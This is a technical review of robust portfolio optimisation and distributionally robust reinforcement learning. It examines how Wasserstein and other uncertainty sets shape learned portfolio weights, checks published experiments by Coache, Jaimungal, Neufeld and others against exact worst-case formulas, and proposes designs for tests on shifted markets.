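Sass and Westphal (2021), in *Robust Utility Maximizing Strategies under Model Uncertainty and their Convergence*, extend the equal-weight result to Merton's continuous-time market. The investor has power or logarithmic utility and doubts only the average growth rates of the stocks. The plausible rates $\mu$ form an ellipsoid around the estimate $\nu$:

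$$(\mu-\nu)^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}(\mu-\nu)\le\kappa^2,$$

where the matrix $\Gamma$ sets its shape. For constant weights, the worst rates in this set lower the portfolio's growth by $\kappa\sqrt{w^\top\Gamma w}$, the counterpart of the penalty above.

Sass and Westphal found the optimal strategy almost explicitly, and it keeps the weights constant over time. They require the investor to hold a fixed share $h$ of wealth in stocks. As $\kappa$ grows, the weights converge to

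$$\frac{h}{\mathbf 1^\top\Gamma^{-1}\mathbf 1}\;\Gamma^{-1}\mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. If the ellipsoid is a ball, this means equal weights, whatever the volatilities. The worst growth rates become negative and, relative to the size of the set, equal across stocks, which leaves the investor little reason to prefer one stock to another.

However, the portfolio converges to equal weights because a ball treats all assets' growth rates as equally uncertain. Sass and Westphal suggest using the covariance matrix of the estimated growth rates as $\Gamma$, since an investor can estimate the average growth of a calm stock more precisely than that of a volatile one. If the estimates come from equally long price histories, this matrix is proportional to the covariance of the returns, and the portfolio converges to the minimum-variance portfolio. For the two assets above, that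 is 90% and 10%, compared with 50% each under a ball.

Sass and Westphal show that if the investor is not required to hold stocks, the best strategy is to hold only the bond once the set includes the case in which every stock grows at the riskless rate. In the earlier Merton example, the investor holds 44.4% in the stock. If the true growth rate may be 6 points lower, which is one standard error after 25 years of data, the stock's advantage over the bond shrinks from 8 points to 2 in the worst case, and the robust share falls to 11.1%. If the growth rate may be 8 points lower, the robust share is zero. An experiment that leaves out cash therefore rules out the most natural response to doubt about returns, which is to move money out of stocks.

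Pflug and Pohl consider an investor who knows the distribution of each asset but not how the assets move together. For CVaR, the worst case is that all assets fall at the same time. The portfolio's CVaR is then the weighted average of the individual CVaRs, which are 17.6% for the calmer asset and 52.7% for the other, so holding only the calmer asset minimizes it. In general, complete uncertainty about dependence leads the investor to hold a single asset. Pflug and Pohl attribute the difference between this result and equal weighting to information, since picking the best asset requires full knowledge of each one and equal weighting requires none.

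| What the investor doubts | Limit for the two assets, if fully invested |
|---|---|
| All returns equally | 50% and 50% |
| Average returns, in proportion to their covariance | 90% and 10% |
| Only how the assets move together | 100% and 0% |

A shift towards equal weights is thus not a general sign of robustness. Whether to expect one depends on the uncertainty set.

### A Wasserstein ball around profit and loss

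Coache and Jaimungal place the ball around a single random number, the cost-to-go. This suits reinforcement learning because the agent can observe costs without knowing the transition probabilities behind them. They also derive an unwelcome consequence of this choice.

Let the quantile function $F^{-1}(u)$ give the quantile of the cost at each share $u$. The risk measures in their paper are weighted averages of the quantiles,

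$$\rho = \int_0^1 \varphi(u)\,F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

with risk weights $\varphi$. For CVaR of the worst 10%, $\varphi$ is 10 for $u$ above 0.9 and zero below. The order-2 Wasserstein distance between two costs is the root of the average squared gap between their quantile functions. If an alternative cost has quantile function $G^{-1}$ and lies within a distance $\varepsilon$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

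$$\int_0^1\varphi(u)\big(G^{-1}(u)-F^{-1}(u)\big)\,du \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|\varphi\|,\qquad \|\varphi\| = \sqrt{\int_0^1\varphi(u)^2\,du}.$$

The bound is reached when the gap is proportional to the risk weights, so that $G^{-1} = F^{-1} + \varepsilon\varphi/\|\varphi\|$. This is a valid quantile function if $\varphi$ never decreases as costs rise, which is true of CVaR. The worst-case risk is then the reference risk plus $\varepsilon\|\varphi\|$, a term that does not depend on the policy.

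Portfolios A and C from the first section, for example, have CVaRs of 9 and 14 for the worst 20%. Here $\|\varphi\|$ is $\sqrt5$, about 2.24, and with a tolerance of 1 the worst case adds 2.24 to each of the two worst losses. The robust values are therefore 11.24 and 16.24. The difference between A and C is 5 at every tolerance.

The same is true over many steps, because a constant tolerance adds the same fixed amount to the risk at every step, whatever the policy. In the 12-month market of Coache and colleagues, the best policy for nested CVaR of the worst 10% has an estimated risk of 0.267 per unit of wealth. A tolerance of 0.01 would add 12 × 0.0316 = 0.379, for a total of 0.646, without changing the best policy. If a trained robust policy differs from the ordinary one under this set, the difference comes from training error, and a higher estimated risk is not evidence that the robust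 policy gives more protection.

Coache and Jaimungal note that letting the tolerance vary with the state can avoid the problem. For example, if the tolerance rises after the market falls, the surcharge is largest when the agent has just lost money. Holding less of the falling assets then lowers the risk of the total.

### Why the two placements disagree

For CVaR, the constants $C$ in $C\kappa\|w\|_2$ and $\|\varphi\|$ in $\varepsilon\|\varphi\|$ are both $1/\sqrt q$, so the two formulas differ only in the radius, which is $\kappa\|w\|_2$ in the first and $\varepsilon$ in the second.

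*Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (2022) proves that projecting a Wasserstein ball of joint returns onto a portfolio gives another Wasserstein ball. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity*, use this result to reduce a problem with many assets to a one-dimensional problem. For Wasserstein distances of order 2, the projected ball is centered on the portfolio's reference loss and has radius $\kappa\|w\|_2$. Setting $\varepsilon = \kappa\|w\|_2$ in Coache and Jaimungal's formula therefore gives the formula of Pflug and colleagues.

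A constant $\varepsilon$ removes the dependence on the weights. It corresponds to a ball of radius $\varepsilon/\|w\|_2$ around the asset returns. This radius is $\varepsilon$ for a portfolio of one asset and $3.16\,\varepsilon$ for a portfolio with equal weights in ten assets. The diversified portfolio is therefore tested against larger errors in the returns, which exactly cancels its advantage.

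*Bounds for Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Tam and Pesenti, 2025) proves a more general relation for payoffs that need not be linear. If a payoff changes by at most $K$ times the change in the underlying values, the outcomes that a return ball of radius $\kappa$ can produce lie inside a ball of radius $K\kappa$ around the payoff. Coache and Jaimungal cite this result to justify their set as an upper bound on uncertainty about several variables. The bound also holds for a constant $\varepsilon$ if $\varepsilon$ is large enough for the most concentrated portfolio allowed, but it is loose for diversified portfolios, and minimising it gives the ordinary portfolio. An agent can therefore minimise a correct upper bound on its worst-case risk without becoming more robust.

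With options, the two sets no longer match exactly. The payoff of a purchased call option is never negative, but a ball around that payoff includes distributions with negative values, which no share price could produce. Tam and Pesenti also give a lower bound, based on the linear part of the portfolio. For example, a portfolio of one share of a stock and half a call option on another has a linear part of size 1, and its payoff changes by at most $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}\approx1.12$ times the change in the two prices. The exact worst case lies between the worst cases for radii of $\kappa$ and $1.12\,\kappa$.

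For plain portfolios, a method that already computes the worst case for one period's profit and loss could use the relation to correct its tolerance, multiplying it by $\|w\|_2$ and recalculating whenever the weights change. Training would then favour diversification directly.

This version also has an exact solution when returns are independent over time, trading is free, the one-step risk measure is coherent, and the worst-case loss never exceeds the investor's wealth. The argument from the previous section still applies, with the one-period risk $\rho(-R)$ replaced by $\rho(-R)+C\kappa\|w\|_2$. The best weights in every period are those of the one-period problem of Pflug and colleagues, so a researcher can compute them without reinforcement learning and compare them with the weights the agent learned.

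Coache and Jaimungal instead keep the ball around the cost-to-go but allow only distributions with the same mean and variance as the reference, so that the amount the worst case adds to the risk depends on the policy.

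## Two robust portfolio experiments in detail

The formulas for worst-case risk give definite predictions for two published experiments. Both experiments used a neural network to choose a portfolio and a Wasserstein ball around the portfolio's profit and loss, and in both the learned weights moved towards equal weights as the tolerance grew. Jaimungal and colleagues studied a single period, where the best portfolio under the exact worst case stays the same as the tolerance grows. Coache and Jaimungal studied twelve periods with a different uncertainty set, which does change the best portfolio, though apparently not towards equal weights.

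### Ten assets and one decision

In Jaimungal and colleagues' experiment, an agent divides its wealth once among ten assets with normally distributed returns. Each successive asset has a higher average return and more volatility. Because the agent makes only one decision, the experiment tests robust optimisation but not planning ahead.

The objective belongs to a family called rank-dependent expected utility, which applies a utility function to each result and then weights the results by their rank. If $u$ is the rank of a result, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the weights in this experiment are

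$$\gamma(u) = \begin{cases} 7.5 & u \le 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.1 < u \le 0.9 \\ 2.5 & u > 0.9. \end{cases}$$

Each tail contains a tenth of the probability, so the agent maximises $0.75\,L + 0.25\,U$, where $L$ is the mean of the worst 10% of results and $U$ the mean of the best 10%. The middle 80% of results do not affect the score. For a normal distribution, $L$ and $U$ lie 1.755 standard deviations below and above the mean, so the score is the mean minus 0.88 standard deviations. For an agent minimising the CVaR of the worst 10%, the score would be the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations, so this agent is half as averse to volatility.

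The uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball of order 1 around the distribution of the portfolio's return. A second neural network, the adversary, searches this ball for the worst distribution. Training alternates between two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the portfolio stays fixed. The algorithm simulates the portfolio's results, the adversary alters them, and repeated updates change the adversary's parameters so that the altered results score as badly as possible. A penalty discourages movements larger than $\varepsilon$.
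2. In the outer loop, the adversary stays fixed. The algorithm changes the portfolio a little in the direction that improves the score of the altered results.

After each outer step, the old adversary is out of date, so the inner loop has to run again. A stopping rule with a 1% threshold determines when the search ends.

Jaimungal and colleagues report the tail means for three tolerances. The last column shows the worst tenth after the adversary has altered the results.

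| Tolerance ε | Mean of worst 10% | Mean of best 10% | Mean of worst 10% after the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.41 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.082 | 0.34 | −0.012 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.29 | −9.942 |

The weights became more equal as the tolerance rose. The paper describes both tail means as moving left, but the figures for the worst tenth rise from 0.073 to about 0.08. If returns are normally distributed, the three pairs of tail means correspond to average returns of about 24%, 21% and 18.5%, with standard deviations of 9.6%, 7.4% and 6.0%, so the agent gave up average return for a narrower spread.

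A tolerance of 1 is unrealistically large. It allows returns to move by 100 percentage points on average. In the worst tenth of outcomes, the adversary used this to produce losses of almost ten times the amount invested, although an investor who owns shares without borrowing can lose only that amount.

### What the exact worst case predicts

The following check is this report's own calculation. Suppose the adversary could produce any distribution in the ball. If it lowers the result at rank $u$ by $d(u)$, the average of $|d(u)|$ may not exceed $\varepsilon$, and the score falls by

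$$\int_0^1 \gamma(u)\,d(u)\,du \;\le\; 7.5\int_0^1 |d(u)|\,du \;\le\; 7.5\,\varepsilon.$$

The adversary reaches this bound by lowering every result in the worst tenth by $10\varepsilon$ and leaving the others unchanged. The average movement is then $0.1\times10\varepsilon=\varepsilon$, and the score falls by $0.75\times10\varepsilon=7.5\varepsilon$. This reduction is the same for every portfolio, like the constant shift in the previous section, so the best weights should not depend on the tolerance.

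The reported tail means make it possible to score each of the three portfolios at each tolerance.

| Portfolio trained at | Score without an adversary | Worst case at ε = 0.001 | Worst case at ε = 0.01 | Worst case at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.001 | 0.157 | 0.150 | 0.082 | −7.343 |
| ε = 0.01 | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.072 | −7.354 |
| ε = 1 | 0.133 | 0.125 | 0.058 | −7.368 |

The portfolio trained at the smallest tolerance is the best in every column, including the last. By the paper's own criterion, the agent trained at a tolerance of 1 is less protected at that tolerance than the agent trained almost without robustness. The 0.025 gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to come from rounding in the tail means.

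By the same formula, an adversary at its limit should lower the worst tenth by $10\varepsilon$, which is 0.01, 0.1 and 10 for the three tolerances. The reported falls are 0.002, 0.094 and 10.022. The adversary therefore did about a fifth of the damage allowed at the smallest tolerance and slightly exceeded the limit at the largest.

Something in the training must therefore have caused the drift, and there are at least three candidates.

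The adversary network may be too limited to produce the exact worst case, in which results just inside the worst tenth fall by $10\varepsilon$ while those just outside stay where they are. A network with smooth outputs spreads this sudden jump over a range of results. That range covers a smaller part of a wide distribution than of a narrow one, so the network may be able to harm a volatile portfolio more than a less volatile one. The agent would then learn to prefer less volatile portfolios.

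The outer gradient may mislead the agent because it holds the adversary fixed. Suppose that at a tolerance of 1 the fixed adversary lowers every return below 12% by 10. A portfolio change that lifts a few returns from 11.9% to 12.1% then seems to avoid a reduction of 10 in each of those cases, although the returns themselves rise by only 0.2 percentage points. The adversary would move its threshold in the next inner loop and cancel this benefit, but the agent has already taken the step.

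The 1% stopping rule may also contribute. If the threshold is 1% of the robust score, it allows an error of about 0.07 at a tolerance of 1, three times the gap between the best and worst portfolios. This explanation is weaker at a tolerance of 0.01, where 1% of the score is less than 0.001 and the portfolio had already lost 0.011.

A simple way to help separate these causes would be to replace the adversary network with the exact rule, recalculate it whenever the portfolio changes, and see whether the drift disappears. The equal-weight theorem of Pflug and colleagues cannot explain the drift, because it does not cover a ball around the portfolio's total return.

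### Eight stocks over six months

Coache and Jaimungal moved to a problem with several decisions. Their paper first appeared online in September 2024, they revised it in April 2025, and the journal SIMODS published it in 2026. The agent starts with wealth of 1 and divides it among eight US stocks in each of 12 periods over six months. It cannot sell short or hold cash.

The prices come from the cointegration model that Coache and colleagues had fitted to daily prices from autumn 2020 to the end of 2021. In a cointegration model, each price can drift, but certain combinations of prices tend to return to a stable level. The fitted model has two such combinations, so returns are partly predictable. Over 100,000 simulated paths, the stocks had the following returns per period of about half a month.

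| Stock | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Carnival | 2.17% | 21.5% |
| Occidental Petroleum | 1.93% | 20.2% |
| American Airlines | 1.37% | 17.0% |
| Lyft | 1.30% | 16.6% |
| Intel | 0.44% | 9.5% |
| Facebook | 0.31% | 7.8% |
| IBM | 0.26% | 7.3% |
| Amazon | 0.25% | 7.1% |

The agent minimises a robust version of nested CVaR. The paper prints the cost of a period as $y_t + y_{t+1}$ but describes it as the change in wealth, so the plus sign is almost certainly a misprint for a minus.

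### A ball that fixes the mean and the variance

A plain ball with a constant tolerance would leave the policy unchanged, so Coache and Jaimungal allow only distributions in the ball that have the same mean and variance as the reference cost-to-go. They note that fixing only the mean would still leave the policy unchanged, while fixing only the second moment (the average squared cost) would change it.

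Their solution for the worst case has an explicit form. Let $F^{-1}(u)$ be the quantile function of the reference cost-to-go, $\mu$ its mean, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\gamma(u)$ the risk weights, which average 1. If the weights never decrease as costs rise, the worst quantile function is

$$F^{-1}_{\text{worst}}(u) = \mu + \frac{\lambda\,\big(F^{-1}(u)-\mu\big) + \gamma(u) - 1}{b}.$$

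This is a blend of the reference costs and the shape of the risk weights. The number $b$ rescales the blend to the original variance, and $\lambda$ sets the proportions so that the distance equals the tolerance. As the tolerance grows, $\lambda$ falls from large values, where the blend is nearly the reference distribution, to zero, where only the shape of the risk weights remains.

The effect on the risk is easier to see in terms of angles. This rewriting is also the report's own, but it follows directly from the formula. Two cost distributions with the same mean and variance are at a squared distance of $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between their quantile functions. A limit on the distance is thus a limit on how far the adversary may turn one profile of costs towards another. Write $\sigma_\gamma$ for the standard deviation of the risk weights and $\rho$ for the ordinary,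 non-robust risk. Then

$$\rho_{\text{robust}} = \mu + \sigma\,\sigma_\gamma\cos(\theta-\alpha), \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\rho-\mu}{\sigma\,\sigma_\gamma}, \qquad \cos\alpha = 1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The angle $\theta$ measures how far the reference costs are from the most harmful shape, and $\alpha$ is how far the tolerance lets them turn toward it. Once $\alpha$ reaches $\theta$, the costs have that shape, and the criterion stays at $\mu + \sigma_\gamma\,\sigma$ for any larger tolerance.

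The experiments use two criteria, which the paper labels $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ and $\text{CVaR}_{0.2}$. According to the paper's scoring function, the subscript is the share of lowest costs left out, so these criteria average the worst 90% and the worst 80% of costs. Both are therefore only mildly risk-averse.

For the worst 90% of outcomes, the risk weight is 1/0.9 on those outcomes and zero on the rest, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1/0.9-1}=1/3$. For the worst 80%, it is $\sqrt{1/0.8-1}=1/2$. At a large tolerance, the one-step criterion therefore becomes the mean cost plus a third or a half of the cost's standard deviation, respectively, and increasing the tolerance further does not change it.

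How quickly it gets there depends on the distribution. The next table assumes normally distributed costs. "Added risk" is the amount by which the criterion exceeds the mean cost, in standard deviations. "Marginal charge" is how much the criterion rises per unit increase in the portfolio's standard deviation at a fixed tolerance, which is what affects the choice of portfolio.

| Tolerance as a multiple of σ | Worst 90%: added risk | Worst 90%: marginal charge | Worst 80%: added risk | Worst 80%: marginal charge |
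|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 0.1 | 0.221 | 0.196 | 0.384 | 0.352 |
| 0.25 | 0.256 | 0.202 | 0.428 | 0.362 |
| 0.5 | 0.302 | 0.228 | 0.479 | 0.405 |
| 0.75 | 0.328 | 0.281 | 0.500 | 0.489 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At small tolerances, the estimated risk rises noticeably but the marginal charge barely changes, so the robust portfolio is almost the same as the ordinary one. The charge reaches its maximum at a tolerance of 0.91 standard deviations for the worst 90% and 0.77 for the worst 80%. If the cost-to-go has a standard deviation of 8% of wealth, tolerances below about 0.02 have very little effect, and those above about 0.07 all have the same effect.

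The maximum effect of this kind of robustness is also small, less than that of a small change in the risk criterion. With normally distributed costs, an agent that averages the worst 90% and guards against the largest possible tolerance adds a penalty of 0.333 per unit of standard deviation, compared with 0.350 for an agent that averages the worst 80% with no robustness.

### The market this agent guards against

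With $\lambda=0$, the formula gives the worst-case distribution exactly. When risk is the average cost over the worst 90% of outcomes, that distribution has a cost of $\mu+\sigma/3$ with probability 90% and $\mu-3\sigma$ with probability 10%. For a portfolio that gains 1% on average with a standard deviation of 8%, this means a loss of about 1.7% with probability 90% and a gain of 25% with probability 10%.

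The criterion ignores the best tenth of outcomes, so this worst-case market concentrates the gains in that tenth and makes all other outcomes slightly worse than average, without a crash. Under a stricter criterion, the CVaR of the worst 10%, the same formula produces a crash, with a 10% chance of a cost three standard deviations above the mean.

Every distribution in the set has the same mean and variance as the reference, so the agent never considers a market in which its portfolio earns less on average or is more volatile, however large the tolerance. This excludes the errors an investor has most reason to fear, such as Carnival's implausibly high average return. The set covers only errors in the shape of the distribution, which matter less than errors in its mean when the criterion is mild.

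### Training with four networks

Because the worst case has a formula, Coache and Jaimungal need no adversary network and no inner loop to train one. But the formula requires the whole distribution of the cost-to-go in every state, and the agent has to learn it. Their algorithm has four networks:

- The policy network takes the state and outputs the portfolio weights through a softmax function.
- A distribution network estimates the probability that the cost-to-go is below any given value. Its last layers have only positive weights, which guarantees that this probability never falls as the value rises.
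- A mean network estimates the average cost-to-go. The distribution network could supply this number, but training was more stable with a separate network.
- A risk network estimates the robust risk of taking a given action in a given state.

In each iteration, the algorithm simulates full price paths and adds random noise to the policy's actions so that the critic trains on a variety of portfolios. For about half of the actions, the noise replaces a quarter of the portfolio with a randomly drawn one. The distribution network learns by comparing its predicted curve, at 501 points, with a step function that jumps at the cost that occurred. The mean network learns from squared errors. The algorithm then uses the formula to generate worst-case costs, and the risk network learns from those through the scoring function for value-at-risk and CVaR.

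The policy update comes last. Its gradient is the usual one for a deterministic policy, which follows the risk network's estimate, plus a correction for how the reference distribution changes with the action. The correction vanishes as the tolerance goes to zero. Each critic network gets five rounds of updates for every policy update. A full run has 500,000 iterations and takes about 24 hours.

Coache and Jaimungal prove that large enough networks can approximate the mean and the robust risk to any accuracy. They only conjecture the same for the distribution network, because restricting its weights to positive values complicates the proof. This network matters most for the robust part of the method, since both the worst-case costs and the correction depend on it.

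### The learned portfolios

With the CVaR of the worst 90% and a tolerance of zero, the agent held a mix of stocks, some with high average returns and others with low volatility. As the tolerance rose, the distribution of profit and loss shifted to the left and the portfolio moved closer to equal weights across all eight stocks. The pattern was the same with the CVaR of the worst 80%, but the agent invested more in the less volatile stocks on average.

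The agent prefers calm stocks more strongly at the stricter CVaR level, which fits the table because the penalty on volatility is higher at that level. The shift towards equal weights is harder to explain. The robust criterion raises the penalty on volatility, which should push the agent towards calm stocks, but equal weights put half the money in the four volatile ones.

A rough calculation, again this report's own, shows the size of the discrepancy. It treats the problem as a single period, uses the simulated means and standard deviations above, and ignores the predictable part of returns. The paper's table omits correlations, so the calculation uses two assumed values for every pair of stocks. It compares a charge of 0.195, for the worst 90% without robustness, with the ceiling of 0.333.

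| Correlation between stocks | Share in the four calm stocks, no robustness | Share in the four calm stocks, largest tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 92% |

In both cases, the largest tolerance moves the best portfolio further from equal weights, which would be 50%. If an agent starts mostly in volatile stocks, as Coache and colleagues found at mild levels in the same simulator, shifting to equal weights moves it toward the best portfolio, but the criterion gives it no reason to stop there. Cointegrated prices and the later periods could change the answer, so the calculation doesn't prove that the learned policy is wrong.

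Incomplete training is another possible explanation, because it also leaves a softmax policy near equal weights. The policy's learning rate starts at three millionths and shrinks during the run. The algorithm's Adam optimiser changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. If all 500,000 steps pointed the same way, a parameter could move by about 0.55. If the gradient were mostly noise, the steps would largely cancel and the parameter would move by about 0.001, leaving the portfolio near its starting point. A larger tolerance gives more influence to the correction term, which relies on an estimated distribution and may be noisy. Repeated runs from different starting weights would show whether the policy stays close to where it began.

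Coache and Jaimungal conclude that larger tolerances give more conservative policies that earn less than the best possible profit. An investor would accept the lower profit only in return for better results when the simulator is wrong. The April 2025 version of the paper describes its results in words and plots and reports none for a shifted market, so it doesn't show whether the policies provide that benefit.

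The paper does propose a way to use such a market. An investor without expert opinion or known bounds would design a test market to guard against, then pick the smallest tolerance at which the robust policy stays close to the ordinary one in the training market and still does relatively well in the test market. Coache and Jaimungal expect this tolerance to protect against other, unknown markets too, but they do not test this. The table above suggests a practical difficulty, since only a limited range of tolerances affects the portfolio. If the test market differs from the simulator mainly in its average returns, there may be no useful tolerance in that range.

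The paper also does not compare the method with any other robust method. It leaves that comparison, and uncertainty sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to future work.

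## Tests on markets that differ from the training model

Coache and Jaimungal tested their policies only in the training market, where a robust policy can show its cost but not its benefit.

A sound test trains a robust and a non-robust policy on the same reference model. The researcher fixes the tolerance and the list of shifted markets before seeing any results, then runs both policies in every market. The report should give both the loss on the reference model and the gain on the shifted ones, because readers need both to calculate how likely a shift must be for the robust policy to do better on average. For example, if the robust policy scores 1 point lower on the reference model and 4 points higher in a shifted market, it has the higher average score when the shifted market's probability is above 1/(1+4), or 20%.

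### Which shifts an uncertainty set contains

The reference market has two stocks with normally distributed yearly returns, volatilities of 20% and a correlation of 0.2. The table shows how far four shifted markets lie from this reference, measured by the Wasserstein distance of order 2 (in percentage points of return) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Shift | Wasserstein distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
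|---|---|---|
| Both average returns fall by 5 points | 7.1 | 0.05 |
| Both volatilities rise to 30% | 14.1 | 0.44 |
| Correlation rises to 0.8 | 10.2 | 0.37 |
| Fatter lower tail: a 2% chance that both stocks lose 40 points more | 2.4 | 0.01 |

A Wasserstein ball with a tolerance of 8 points contains the first and last of these markets but not the other two. Wasserstein distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence rank the shifts in the same order here, but only because a normal distribution gives some probability to every return. If the reference model is a list of historical returns, a Kullback–Leibler set can only reweight that list, so it contains none of the four markets at any tolerance. *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (Neufeld and Sester, 2022) therefore recommends such sets only to users confident about which outcomes are possible.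 Coache and Jaimungal's set, which fixes the mean and variance of the cost-to-go, also excludes all four markets for an investor who holds both stocks.

The length of a period matters too. Over one month, the fall in average returns is a twelfth of its yearly size, while the rise in volatility shrinks only by a factor of √12. Covering the volatility shift takes a monthly tolerance of 4.1 points, and a ball of that size also contains markets in which both stocks lose an extra 2.9 points on average every month, or about 35 points a year. An agent with many short periods therefore can't cover higher volatility this way without also preparing for implausibly large falls in average returns.

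When a market changes regime, such as from a calm spring to a turbulent autumn, both the timing and the size of the shift matter. A rectangular uncertainty set covers such a change if each month's distribution stays within the tolerance, but a set that assumes the same model for the whole horizon does not. In tests on held-out historical data, the researcher does not know in advance how far the market will be from the training model, and a real period usually mixes several shifts.

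### One shift, two robust policies

A robust policy can fail to outperform a non-robust one even in a market inside its uncertainty set. Suppose an investor scores a portfolio by its average return minus its variance and divides all wealth between two uncorrelated stocks, each with a volatility of 20%. The estimated average returns are 8% for stock A and 4% for stock B. The best non-robust portfolio has 75% in A.

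One robust investor doubts both averages and allows for any pair within 6 percentage points of the estimates in straight-line distance. Another trusts the estimate for A, which has a long price history, but allows for B's average being up to 2 points lower than estimated. The table shows the scores in per cent.

| Policy | Share in A | Reference market | A's average falls to 2% | B's average falls to −2% | Worst market within 6 points |
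|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 75% | 4.50 | 0.00 | 3.00 | −0.24 |
| Robust, doubts both stocks | 62% | 4.37 | 0.63 | 2.11 | 0.00 |
| Robust, doubts only B | 87.5% | 4.38 | −0.88 | 3.63 | −0.93 |

Both robust policies do about 0.13 points worse than the non-robust policy on the reference market. When A's average falls, the policy that allows for uncertainty about both stocks beats the non-robust one, and it is worth using if the probability of this fall is above 17%. The policy that allows for uncertainty only about B does worse than the non-robust one when A's average falls, because it moved money into A.

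The 6-point set also contains the market in which B's average falls to −2%, but the policy trained on that set scores 0.9 points below the non-robust one there. The robust policy is guaranteed to score at least 0.00 in every market in the set, while the non-robust policy can fall to −0.24. Robust training therefore improves the worst case by about a quarter of a point, but a test on a single shifted market can show a much larger gain or loss.

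### A betting game with nine test markets

Neufeld and Sester give an example outside finance that follows this design almost completely. In each round the agent sees how many of ten coins came up heads. It can bet a dollar that the next throw will have more heads or fewer, or it can sit out. A tie loses the bet. The agent trains on fair coins, with a Wasserstein ball of order 1 around the distribution of the next count. The researchers then test it over 100,000 rounds with coins whose probability of heads ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows total profit in dollars for half of these cases. The results for the other half nearly mirror these.

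| Policy | Heads 0.1 | Heads 0.2 | Heads 0.3 | Heads 0.4 | Heads 0.5 (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | −31,386 | −18,438 | −1,567 | 22,892 | 35,082 |
| Tolerance 0.5 | −24,728 | 4,554 | 16,491 | 13,323 | 9,920 |
| Tolerance 1 | −8,174 | 15,201 | 11,091 | 4,387 | 2,050 |
| Tolerance 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a tolerance of 0.5, the robust agent gives up 72% of its profit with fair coins. If the only alternative is a probability of 0.3, that alternative must be at least 58% likely for robustness to be worth the lost profit. At a tolerance of 2, the agent never bets.

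A coin with probability $p$ is at a distance of $10\,|p-0.5|$ from a fair coin, so a tolerance of 1 covers probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. The non-robust policy earns far more within that range. The policy with a tolerance of 1 is the best policy at 0.2 and 0.8, where the distance is three times its tolerance.

The reason is that the set also contains distributions that no biased coin could produce. After four heads, a bet on more heads gains 24.6 cents on average. Moving the probability of exactly five heads, 24.6%, down to four heads uses only 0.246 of the tolerance and turns the gain into an equal loss. After six heads, moving the same probability up to six does the same to a bet on fewer heads. The agent therefore guards against a coin that is biased towards tails after a low count and towards heads after a high one. This is the rectangular set described earlier, and the caution it produces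 helps only when the real bias is much larger than the tolerance implies.

Neufeld and Sester also prove that, if the true model is inside the set, the robust value is below the best value under the true model by at most an amount proportional to the tolerance. For the coin game at a tolerance of 0.5, this limit is about 5.3 dollars of discounted profit. With their discount factor of 0.45, no policy can earn more than about 1.8 dollars, so the limit is uninformative here.

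Their test on market data is much smaller. The agent predicts whether Apple's next daily return will be strongly negative, slightly negative, slightly positive or strongly positive, where strong means more than 1% in either direction. It trains on 2,200 daily returns from January 2010 to September 2018 and is tested on 100 returns from October 2018 to 26 February 2019 (a table caption gives 10 January, which is too early for 100 returns). Strong returns made up 43% of the training data and 57% of the test data. The robust policy predicted 28.72% correctly, the non-robust one 23.40%, and a rule that always picks the most common class in the training data 21.27%. These shares correspond to 27, 22 and 20 correct predictions out of 94. Random guessing would get 23 or 24 right on average, so the robust policy's lead over guessing is small for a sample of this size.

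### Five stocks in falling, volatile and rising markets

Neufeld, Sester and Šikić (2023) run a larger experiment on real prices in *Markov Decision Processes under Model Uncertainty*. The agent trades Apple, Microsoft, Google, eBay and Amazon. It sees the last ten daily returns and can buy or short each stock up to a fixed amount. Its reward is the day's profit minus $\lambda$ times the estimated variance of that profit, with $\lambda$ set to 0 or ½. The training data run from January 2010 to September 2018.

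The researchers compare two uncertainty sets. One is a Wasserstein ball around a reference model that draws from past daily returns and is more likely to pick those that followed ten days similar to the latest ten. The other, called parametric, contains normal distributions whose means and covariances stay close to those of the latest ten days. The tests cover three later periods: a falling market of 68 trading days, a volatile one of 99 days without a trend, and a rising one of 78 days. Each set has its own non-robust version, with a tolerance of zero. The paper has no equal-weight baseline.

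After seeing the results, Neufeld and colleagues recommend an intermediate tolerance for each set, 0.05 for the Wasserstein ball and 0.025 for the parametric set. The table compares total profit at these tolerances and lists the non-robust policy first in each pair.

| Set and variance penalty | Falling market | Volatile market | Rising market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, λ = 0 | −1.04 / 0.08 | −0.32 / −0.13 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
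| Wasserstein, λ = ½ | −0.56 / −0.55 | −0.27 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.69 |
| Parametric, λ = 0 | −0.38 / −0.14 | −0.07 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.04 |
| Parametric, λ = ½ | −0.57 / −0.08 | −0.26 / 0.02 | 0.44 / 0.03 |

The robust policy did better than the non-robust policy in every falling and volatile test in the table. In the rising market, the non-robust policy earned the most in three of the four comparisons, and the recommended robust policies earned 58% to 94% less. In the fourth, which used a Wasserstein ball with a variance penalty, the recommended robust policy earned 0.69 and the non-robust policy earned 0.42. A robust policy with a smaller tolerance of 0.01 earned 1.47. The paper's discussion describes the non-robust approach as the most profitable in the rising period, which is not true of this fourth case.

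Beating the non-robust policy in a falling market is weak evidence, because any policy that takes less risk does so. The experiment used four positive tolerances for each combination of set and penalty, giving 32 robust results across the falling and volatile periods. The robust policy beat the non-robust one in 31 of them. An agent that never traded would have made zero profit and beaten the non-robust policy in all eight combinations of set, penalty and period. Only 13 of the 32 robust results were above zero.

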